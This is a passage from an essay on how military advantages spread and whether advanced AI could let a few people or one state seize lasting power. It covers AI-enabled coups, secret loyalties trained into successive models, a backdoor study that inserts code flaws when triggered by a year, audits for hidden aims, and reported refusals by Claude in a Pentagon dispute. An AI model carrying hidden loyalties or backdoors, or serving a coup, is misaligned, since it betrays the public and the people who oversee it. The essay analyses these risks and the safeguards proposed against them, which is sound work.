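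| Weapon | First effective use | Spread | Counter | What endured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chariot, Near East | In large forces by the 15th century BC | All the great kingdoms by the 14th century BC | Javelin-men around 1200 BC (disputed); cavalry replaced it from the 9th century BC | State supply of horses to the army |
| Crossbow, China | By 341 BC | All the major states before 230 BC | None that made it useless | Conscription, which the Han kept |
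| Crossbow, western Europe | 11th and 12th centuries | Kings, towns and mercenaries by about 1200 | Plate armour, in part | The nobles' land and military command |
| Siege cannon, western Europe | 1420s and 1430s; mobile guns by 1477 | Princes and many towns by the 1460s | Earthen wall at Pisa, 1500; trace italienne by about 1520 | French rule in Normandy, Gascony and Brittany |

Armies used chariots on a large scale for about six centuries, but no kingdom had them to itself for nearly that long. The Hyksos lost northern Egypt after about 120 years, once the Egyptians had chariots too. A ruling group can benefit from a weapon for as long as it stays useful and the group's own subjects can't get it, even if every neighbouring country has it. Advantages within a country can therefore last much longer than advantages between countries.

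### Money and reorganisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains how fast new ways of fighting spread by how much money and reorganisation they require. He calls this adoption-capacity theory and restates it in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian firms already make something similar. Reorganisation means changing how a military recruits, trains and fights. It is hardest when a new method threatens what the military thinks its job is, or the standing of the officers who run it.

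The aircraft carrier was expensive and disruptive. The British navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships, and they valued carriers mainly as bases for aircraft that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. American and Japanese officers, who were less committed to battleships, turned carriers into floating airfields that could attack on their own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed. Most countries didn't try. Horowitz found that they much preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

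Nuclear weapons are expensive but require comparatively little reorganisation, and even a few crude ones make a state dangerous. Horowitz concludes that they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else, and that more states could acquire them as the cost fell.

Suicide bombing is cheap, but Horowitz argues that old and successful groups such as the Provisional IRA could not easily change their habits to adopt it, whereas al-Qaeda could. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum on international history and security, object that he judges a group's flexibility by its age when its size would be a better guide. As their objection shows, it is generally hard to tell how flexible an organisation is before it has tried to change, so a historian can explain almost any failure afterwards as a lack of flexibility. Horowitz admits that arguments about a military's culture run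 a similar risk.

His theory fits the chariot fairly well. Chariots were expensive, but a kingdom that already had a palace administration and a nobility did not have to change much to use them. This would explain why chariots spread among rich kingdoms but were rare among poor hill peoples.

Most of the lasting advantage came from military organisation, which spread much more slowly than the weapons did. The crossbow was cheap and spread widely, but a medieval European king could not have copied Qin's conscription without the cooperation of nobles who stood to lose by it. Similarly, far more towns and lords owned cannon than could keep a siege train in the field.

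Prussia gained a lead from organisation alone. By the mid-nineteenth century every European country could get railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move large forces quickly. Other armies then reorganised to do the same.

### Have modern weapons become harder to copy?

Before 1914, a rich industrial country could often copy its rivals' best weapons within a few years. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this has become much harder because weapons are so much more complex. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while one of the 2010s had about 300,000. Any component may interfere with any other, so the number of possible problems grows much faster than the number of parts (*n*):

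possible pairs of parts = *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. In most pairs, the two parts don't affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

Weapons engineers learn much of what they know by trial and error, and they can't write all of it down. Gilli and Gilli call this tacit knowledge. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a single defector could reveal only a fraction of what they knew. Even the United States has lost such knowledge. When it needed more of a secret nuclear-warhead material called Fogbank, it found few records, and almost all the experts had left. Making the material again took ten years and over $90 million.

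Countries trying to copy a technology may also lack the tools to make it. Soviet spies learned how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers, including Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship armed almost entirely with heavy guns, which made all earlier battleships obsolete. German yards had little more than a decade's experience of building warships, and the German navy had ignored early reports of the design. Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets shot about equally well, with 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hitting.

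China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for American stealth aircraft, and China also obtained an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. Between 2010 and 2015 it spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft. Its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the American F-22, which had entered service twelve years earlier.

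Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that *Dreadnought* and stealth aren't really comparable. The ship rearranged existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of the idea before Britain, whereas stealth required new research. He considers precision-guided weapons a fairer modern comparison, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. He adds that many industrial countries can build cruise or ballistic missiles, so their spread depends mainly on which governments want them. He says the same of nuclear weapons.

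In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli answered that China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth. They noted that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

China has since moved faster than Gilli and Gilli's article might have suggested. In December 2024, photographs appeared of two new Chinese combat aircraft, which observers described as "sixth generation", one generation beyond the F-22. An analyst at the Lowy Institute (2025), an Australian think tank, wrote that people generally underestimate the pace of China's military modernisation. In *China's sixth-gen fighter jet leaves US Air Force officials*, Wong (2025) reported that American officers were showing more urgency about building their own. The photographs reveal little about engines or software, which Gilli and Gilli consider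 especially hard to get right. Their claim that copying is slow and expensive still looks sound, although a rival delayed by twenty or thirty years can eventually catch up.

Their argument is also mainly about copying. They accept that a counter can cancel the benefit of a new weapon, but point out that the counter doesn't give a state the same ability to act far from home. But a counter is enough for the many states that only want to avoid conquest. Pisa, for example, did not need a siege train to hold off Florence for nine more years after 1500.

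### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

If rivals take decades to copy a military advantage, the side that holds it may have time to turn a small lead into lasting rule. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a few hundred Europeans did this within years. He wanted to show that an AI system could take over the world without an enormous advantage, though he says that he is not a historian and that these cases prove nothing about AI.

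Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost control of the capital Tenochtitlan in 1520 and captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and he captured ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

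Kokotajlo thinks these men had better weapons than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better ones. He attributes the rest of their success to skill in strategy and diplomacy gained from earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico.

However, the Spaniards did only a small part of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. The people of Tlaxcala and other cities had their own reasons to destroy the Aztec empire. Kokotajlo reasonably counts these alliances as evidence of Cortés's diplomatic skill, but no diplomat could have recruited such an army in a country united against him.

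Disease is the other common objection. Kokotajlo replied to readers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés did, that it killed his allies too, and that he still had to fight a huge army for Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. He should probably have kept it, because smallpox killed the Aztecs' new emperor months before the siege of Tenochtitlan, and Pizarro arrived in Peru during an epidemic and a civil war.

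Afonso is better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, because neither plague nor civil war explains his victories. But he achieved less than Kokotajlo suggests. He failed to take Aden in 1513, did not secure Hormuz until 1515, and never tried to rule the inland empires.

The conquistadors had some large failures, though Kokotajlo says they had few. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. In southern Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback, destroyed the Spanish towns in their territory after 1598 and stayed independent until the nineteenth century.

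Disease probably did more to prolong Spanish rule than to establish it. Epidemics killed most of the native population of Mexico over the century after the conquest, while ships kept bringing Spaniards. Kokotajlo himself suggests that disease may have helped the Spaniards break their promises to their allies and dominate them. Spain ruled Mexico for three hundred years, long after local people had learned to use horses and steel.

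### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a far greater advantage in weapons after 1945 than Cortés did, but made much less use of it. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own first bomb on 29 August 1949. During those four years the United States neither conquered nor disarmed the Soviet Union, and its monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

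One reason is that it had few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. None was ready to drop, and it took 39 men over two days to assemble one. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that ordinary aircraft would have needed about 2,100 tons of bombs to do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. At that rate, the stockpile of 1948 was worth:

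50 × 2,100 = 105,000 tons

Allied aircraft dropped more than ten times as much on Germany, which surrendered only after armies had overrun it.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. But it did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to around 1.6 million in 1947, so it lacked the troops to occupy a country that large.

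American leaders also had little wish to start such a war. Some officers and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. But President Harry Truman saw the bomb as a weapon that killed women and children, and he kept the decision to use it in his own hands. A democratic government would also have had to persuade a public tired of war.

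Truman's advisers also expected the American nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists finished four years earlier, partly because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given them details of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which they copied closely. One spy could tell them a great deal about a 1945 weapon, but they still needed an enormous industrial effort to make the plutonium.

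The shortage of bombs is a good explanation of why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in the first three years, but a weaker one after that. By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, yet Truman publicly rejected a preventive war. The Soviet army still threatened western Europe, but unwillingness to start a war must be a large part of the explanation.

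The United States kept its influence after it lost its nuclear monopoly. In April 1949, four months before the first Soviet nuclear test, it founded NATO with Canada and ten European countries. These countries wanted American protection, and wanted it more once the Soviet Union had a bomb.

### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

A leader has to win and make the gains secure before others catch up:

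time to win + time to secure the gains < time until rivals copy or counter the weapon

Attackers with mobile siege guns had 23 years, from 1477 to 1500, before the Pisans found a counter. Charles VIII secured Brittany within that time, but not Naples. In Mexico, nobody could match the Spaniards' ships and guns during the two years Cortés needed to take the capital, or for a long time afterwards. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and US planners doubted that bombing could win the war.

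To keep its gains, the winner needs a source of power that lasts after the weapon has spread. Charles had one in Brittany through his marriage to the duke's heir. The French crown also let the Bretons keep many of their privileges, so they had less reason to rebel. Charles had nothing comparable in Naples.

Income matters even more over the long run. Horowitz argues that no country can keep its military superiority for long without an economy to support it. OpenAI argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. But even a much richer country may face a serious rival. Lind (2024) compared great powers since 1820 and found that some competed vigorously with only a quarter or a third of the leading state's economic output. The Soviet Union had about 44% of American output at its peak. A country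 that wants a permanent lead therefore has to stay ahead of much poorer countries, or prevent them from arming.

Japan's Tokugawa shoguns prevented their rivals at home from arming, and stayed secure against them for two centuries. But they could not stop other countries from improving their weapons. In 1853 American steam warships arrived near the shogun's capital and demanded that Japan open its ports. Several lords began buying modern foreign arms, and in 1868 they overthrew the shogunate.

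## Could AI let a few people rule without the cooperation of many?

New weapons changed how many people a ruler needed, and which ones, but rulers always needed some. The lords who overthrew the shogun in 1868 needed men willing to fight for them. So did the rulers who relied on chariots, crossbows and cannon, and the men they needed could refuse, bargain or rebel. Urban the gunmaker changed employers, Charles V's unpaid troops sacked Rome, and Qin's conscripts killed their officers.

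Advanced AI could let a few people rule without the cooperation of many if machines did the fighting, guarding and paperwork. Power within a country could then become more concentrated than it was under charioteers or kings with siege guns. How likely this is depends partly on how much of that work AI can take over, and partly on how well the reluctance of soldiers and officials to obey has protected people from their rulers.

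Rulers' need for the cooperation of soldiers and police has sometimes protected the public well. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers, together roughly one inhabitant in sixty. Yet that October the security forces in Leipzig did not fire on some 70,000 demonstrators, and a month later border guards in Berlin opened the gates without clear orders. In June of the same year, however, Chinese soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing. General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops into the city, but his superiors replaced him and went ahead.

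### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would use AI in place of the people it would otherwise have to win over. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a detailed case for worrying about this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote, though they considered it plausible within five or ten years.

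A leader might obtain loyal machines openly. Forethought imagines a country that buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so he insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but don't specify which takes priority when they conflict. If he later orders something illegal, some of the robots may obey. This could happen without anyone planning a coup in advance. Writing a better rule is hard because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities disagree about what the law is.

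The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell his AI systems to train their successors to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. If those successors designed the next generation, the loyalty could pass down until it reached systems that the army bought. Researchers have shown on a small scale that a model can hide such behaviour. In 2024 a team trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Forethought accepts that anyone who tried to build a secret loyalty into a major system today would probably be noticed by colleagues, because it takes so much technical work. The attempt would be easier to hide if AI did that work and few human developers remained to check it.

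A few people might also have far better AI than everyone else. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release models with the most dangerous abilities. Executives or senior officials with exclusive access to these models could use them to hack the army's robots, find loopholes in the constitution or build weapons in secret.

Secret weapons-building seems the least likely of these. A private army needs factories, metal and electricity, and Forethought's scenario works only if AI has already automated most physical labour and one project is far ahead of the rest. The scenario of an openly loyal army rests on much weaker assumptions. Armies have always wanted obedient soldiers, and a government under threat might buy obedient machines without thinking much about coups.

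### Fifty commanders or five

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a president orders an illegal seizure of power that requires 50 unit commanders to comply, and each of them has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently:

chance that all comply = (1 − chance that one refuses)^number of commanders

Suppose a president needs 50 commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI lets each commander control ten times as many forces, the president needs only five. Even if each commander is no more willing to break the law, the chance that all of them comply rises to 0.95^5, or about 77%, because fewer people could refuse.

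In real coups, however, officers' decisions depend on each other. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that each officer mainly tries to work out what the others will do. Few want to be on the losing side or start a civil war. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, often by seizing a radio station and announcing that they have already won.

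Spain's failed coup of February 1981 shows how much these expectations matter. Civil Guards seized the parliament and a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia, while several other regional commanders waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos telephoned them, then appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution, and by the next day the coup had collapsed.

The odds change if the officers watch one another. Suppose that in nine attempts out of ten the plot looks likely to succeed, and each commander has only a 1% chance of refusing. In the tenth it looks likely to fail, and each has a 41% chance. The average chance of refusal is still 5%, but all the commanders now comply about 54% of the time if there are 50 of them, and about 86% of the time if there are five. Cutting the number of commanders still helps the president, but far less than in the first calculation.

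Both calculations also assume that a single refusal stops the coup, which is often untrue, as General Xu's case shows. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in the past when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

AI could help plotters even if the army still consists of people. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers all rely on the same AI system for advice. Someone who controls the system could use it to tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as announcing the coup from a captured radio station, and each officer would get the message from a system he trusted for advice.

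If copies of one AI model replaced the commanders, their number would hardly matter, because copies with the same training would respond to the same order in nearly the same way. If the model had a 5% chance of refusing, all 50 copies would comply about 95% of the time. But if the model reliably refused illegal orders, all 50 units would refuse them, which no human army can guarantee. The people who trained the model and those who could change it would therefore make the decisive choices.

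### Arguments from the end of the gun age

In *The future of war is the future of society*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) revisits his 2013 prediction that autonomous armed drones would become cheaper than infantry at any scale. He had argued, much as Orwell did, that cheap guns gave power to ordinary people, and that guerrillas with AK-47s could still defy the strongest countries. He expected drones to take that power away, causing huge social upheaval.

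Only part of the prediction has come true, though Smith now considers it "utterly vindicated". Drones dominate the war in Ukraine, but Smith writes that people still pilot them. Nobody has yet seen what happens to a society whose army no longer needs infantry.

His history is also too simple, as the early Swiss victories and the late arrival of the vote show. Smith is more careful elsewhere in the essay. He points out that steppe peoples had most of the Mongols' bow and riding technology a thousand years before Genghis Khan, who added promotion by merit, written administration and better coordination. The largest gunpowder wars came long after the first guns, once states had learned to tax and borrow on a large scale. This is close to Morillo's view that organisation matters more than weapons. If it holds for drones too, their political effects will depend heavily on who organises the factories,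 the software and the crews.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026), an essay on an internet forum, lists three common explanations for the success of democracies over the past two centuries. Guns made large numbers of ordinary men the strongest force on the battlefield. People accepted higher taxes from governments they regarded as their own. And a movement strong enough to win a civil war could usually win an election instead, so democracies wasted less on fighting over who should rule.

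Automation could weaken all of these except perhaps the last. A government would not need popular support to produce smart weapons in automated factories, or willing taxpayers if most of its income came from automated industry. The essay compares robot police to the enforcers that empires recruited from a different ethnic group than the people they controlled, so that they would feel less sympathy. Robots would feel none and would be hard to bribe. The essay presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and says hackers and saboteurs will probably still be able to disrupt large systems.

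*Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites shared power with everyone else, and distinguishes two military explanations that people often conflate. Rulers may have feared armed citizens, or they may have needed citizens as soldiers.

Von Knebel finds little support for the idea that fear of armed citizens produced democracy. Countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi had about 15 guns for every 100 people, and the rebels of 2011 still needed NATO aircraft to defeat him. Von Knebel gives more weight to rulers' need for soldiers, since many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars. If drones and robots replace conscripts, rulers will have less reason to offer political rights in return for service.

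But he also cites contrary research, which concludes that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany extended the vote to prevent unrest. Crowds and strikes can frighten a government even when few people own guns, so the evidence about gun ownership doesn't settle whether fear mattered. The link between conscription and the vote is also loose, since Britain extended the vote in 1867 and 1884 without conscription.

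Von Knebel thinks that automating ordinary work threatens democracy more than automating armies does. He acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data, and that many other things changed at the same time. His review clearly explains how automation might remove old reasons for sharing power, but it can't establish how likely that is. Hariri and Wingender's research on modern autocracies is better evidence that weapons help rulers resist democracy, although people operated the weapons it covers.

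### What drones have changed in Ukraine

The same technology might instead spread force more widely. A small drone that a pilot steers using its camera feed generally costs a few hundred dollars, and a beginner can learn to fly one in weeks or months, so it meets both of Quigley's criteria for an amateur weapon.

By late 2025 drones were causing most daily casualties in Ukraine, according to the military analyst Michael Kofman, whom Smith quotes. Kofman describes a "kill zone" in which drones and artillery threaten anything within 20 to 25 km of the foremost troops. Ukraine kept very few infantry at the front, and in many brigades a growing share of the casualties were drone operators and supply troops. Most Ukrainian units had a platoon, company or battalion equipped with ground robots, which reduced casualties but needed more skill to use. Artillery remained important, particularly when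 fog, wind or rain grounded the drones.

Armies in this war need fewer riflemen at the front, but they still need many people. Someone has to fly each drone, prepare its explosives and move the crew before the enemy finds them. Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, so many crews control their drones through a long fibre-optic cable. Smith observes that the supply of skilled pilots limits how many drones an army can use at once. Each side hunts the other's crews, and Russia's Rubicon units, which specialise in this, also teach their methods to other units.

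A lone citizen with a cheap drone might kill a ruler, as the crossbowman at Châlus killed a king, but could not defeat the army. A reader of Smith's essay says Ukraine makes about 4 million combat drones, apparently per year. At an assumed price of $500 each, these would cost $2 billion, not counting pilots or radar. Even a fairly poor state can spend that much, but a rebel group could hardly do so.

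The balance could shift either way as drones become able to find and attack targets by themselves. An army would no longer be short of pilots, and it could replace drone crew members who might refuse an order. But rebels would benefit from the same software if they could get it. Von Knebel cites a forecast that autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside governments within two decades. In that case, rulers might still have reason to share power to avoid revolt, though terrorists and criminals would have the weapons too. A government would presumably try to prevent this spread by controlling the supply of chips, batteries and software, much as Japan's shoguns controlled gun-making.

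### Could a ruler do without consent?

Beating an army is often easier than governing the people it defended. Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raised this objection and debated it at length. One wrote that rulers must persuade people to accept their authority, and he saw no reason why robots would be better at this than riflemen. A modern economy produces little for a government if its workers strike, hide information or damage equipment. Mass protests can force even an established government to treat its own cities as occupied territory.

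Another reader replied that this matters only while the ruler wants something from the population. If robots dig the mines and run the factories, this reader argued, he can guard those and ignore everyone else. The first reader answered that no practical number of robots could protect mines from a hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill people or drive them out. A third reader suggested that the answer might depend on whether the ruler was willing to do this.

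A ruler could do without people's consent only if the economy could run with very few people. He would also have to be willing to use extreme violence, or be able to watch everyone so closely that he seldom needed it. Having robot soldiers would not guarantee either condition.

If automated industry replaced taxes on ordinary people as a government's main source of revenue, a general strike would cost the government much less. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue by taxing people's wages and spending, and a general strike halves both. It loses 40% of its revenue. If those taxes bring in only 10%, the same strike costs it 5%. Forethought and von Knebel both compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments are often less accountable to their citizens because they don't rely on them for taxes. Some oil monarchies still spend generously on their citizens, so unaccountable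 rule needn't mean poverty or mass killing.

Machines also need people to supply, repair and program them. In 2011 the US Air Force reportedly needed about 170 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock, more than it needed for a mission by a manned F-16 fighter. Many of them analysed the drone's surveillance data, work that AI can increasingly do. Mechanics, fuel suppliers and chip makers are harder to replace. Forethought expects capable robots to take over such jobs eventually, and cites an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from about 18 dollars an hour to under 1 dollar.

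Until then, a ruler might depend on far fewer people, each of them more dangerous to him. In 1622 the Janissaries, on whom the Ottoman sultans depended, deposed Osman II, who was killed soon afterwards. A few dozen engineers who could reprogram or disable a robot army might be in a similar position. They could protect everyone else by refusing to cooperate, or they could take power themselves. This second possibility is part of what Forethought fears from company executives.

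### Rules, audits and several suppliers

Forethought proposes safeguards against each danger. Developers should train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant hidden loyalties. Governments should prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, for instance by requiring several senior officials to approve certain orders. Independent auditors should search AI models for hidden aims. Companies should share strong AI with enough people, both inside and outside government and the legislature, that no small group has sole access to it.

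Audits can uncover a language model's hidden aim, at least in small tests. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue one and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could not examine the model's internal workings or its training data, failed. This supports Forethought's demand that auditors get full access. But the hidden aim was fairly simple, and nobody had used AI more capable than the auditors' own to design it.

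Forethought also wants armies to use AI from several independent companies. Suppose each company's model has a 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that the whole robot army has one. With four independent suppliers, the chance that all four models have secret loyalties is 0.1^4, or 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. If a few battalions are enough to seize power, adding suppliers could make a coup attempt more likely. Using several suppliers protects the country only if the loyal systems would recognise the attempt and resist it.

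A leader who wants power might remove such rules. Forethought replies that he could not remove all of them alone, because a government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service and other officials would defend their own share of control. It adds that many people seize power only when they see an easy opportunity, so even imperfect rules could prevent some coups. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on companies and officials being able to keep refusing a government's demands.

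### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic tested this in 2026 when it refused some of the US military's demands. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026), the defence department insisted in a memo of 9 January on using commercial AI for any legal purpose, regardless of its makers' policies. Anthropic, whose Claude was the first leading AI model on the government's classified networks, would not allow it to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. An official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop their usual restrictions for Pentagon work, though only one of them had so far accepted the full "all lawful purposes" standard.

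Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He announced the decision in February and made it formal on 3 March, issuing a designation under each of two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

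The D.C. Circuit majority treated possible refusals by Claude as a security risk. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited two incidents: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. The judges accepted that Anthropic probably had good motives, but held that the law was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

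The ruling makes one of Forethought's safeguards harder to apply, because a company that builds in limits the government dislikes now risks losing all its defence work. The department asked only for lawful uses, so the ruling doesn't require military AI to obey illegal orders, but a government that wanted to misuse AI would insist that its orders were lawful.

The government's concern that Anthropic could influence how Claude behaved also has some force, because a company that can build in a restriction could in principle build in a secret loyalty. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The court still found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

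Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance would violate basic rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These objections were not mainly about coups. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from using AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October. Anthropic was in much the same position as General Xu, whose superiors could call on other commanders.

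Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In October, seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request, arguing that the department had never explained why it should have a capacity for mass domestic surveillance (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse predicted that the judges would probably agree to a rehearing, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

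## Could AI give one state or company a lasting lead over all others?

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other companies had similar models. It would not have had that choice if only one company could build them. A government would also lack alternatives if a rival had AI that nobody else could match. Some people in the field expect the first builder of sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. The United States did not gain such an advantage from 1945 to 1949, even though it alone had nuclear weapons.

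### How a lead of months might grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this expectation the dominance doctrine and reconstructs it from its supporters' statements. Its supporters expect that once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, progress will no longer depend on how many talented people a company can hire. The leader's better systems will make further improvements faster than its rivals' weaker ones, so the lead will grow. The leader will then use its systems to design weapons and run the factories that make them. Eventually it will be able to disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and stop them from building advanced AI of their own.

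Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In a presentation to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A company raising money has an obvious reason to make such a prediction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its owner could run 10,000 copies at once. Even if this made AI progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The result could be superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

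Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

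Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into under ten years, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's. If AI improved especially fast, he thinks even a few months could be enough, because the leader might disable a rival's forces by hacking before building any new weapons. Lawfare reported that he was raising money for an investment fund based on this thesis.

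The Gulf War comparison depends on how much faster research becomes:

lead in ordinary progress = lead on the calendar × speed-up

If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, the size of the gap in the Gulf War. A four-month lead would equal only 40 months, and research would have to go 60 times as fast as normal for it to equal 20 years. If a follower reaches the same speed four months later, the lead stops growing unless the leader keeps accelerating and the follower can't copy its methods.

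Slow experiments could prevent large speed-ups. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, and AI does the thinking 100 times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 100) ≈ 2

Research could become ten times as fast only if experiments took up no more than about 9% of the original time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a century of technological progress in under ten years, but says that drug development would speed up less than mathematics. Weapons designers also have to build and test their designs, though AI might let them replace some tests with simulations.

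### Getting past nuclear weapons

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take no position on whether superintelligence will give anyone a decisive military advantage, but they describe what such an advantage would require. The leader's military strength would have to rise very quickly, because other states would notice a gradual rise and either keep pace or interfere. The leader would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because it could not freely impose its will on a state that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack.

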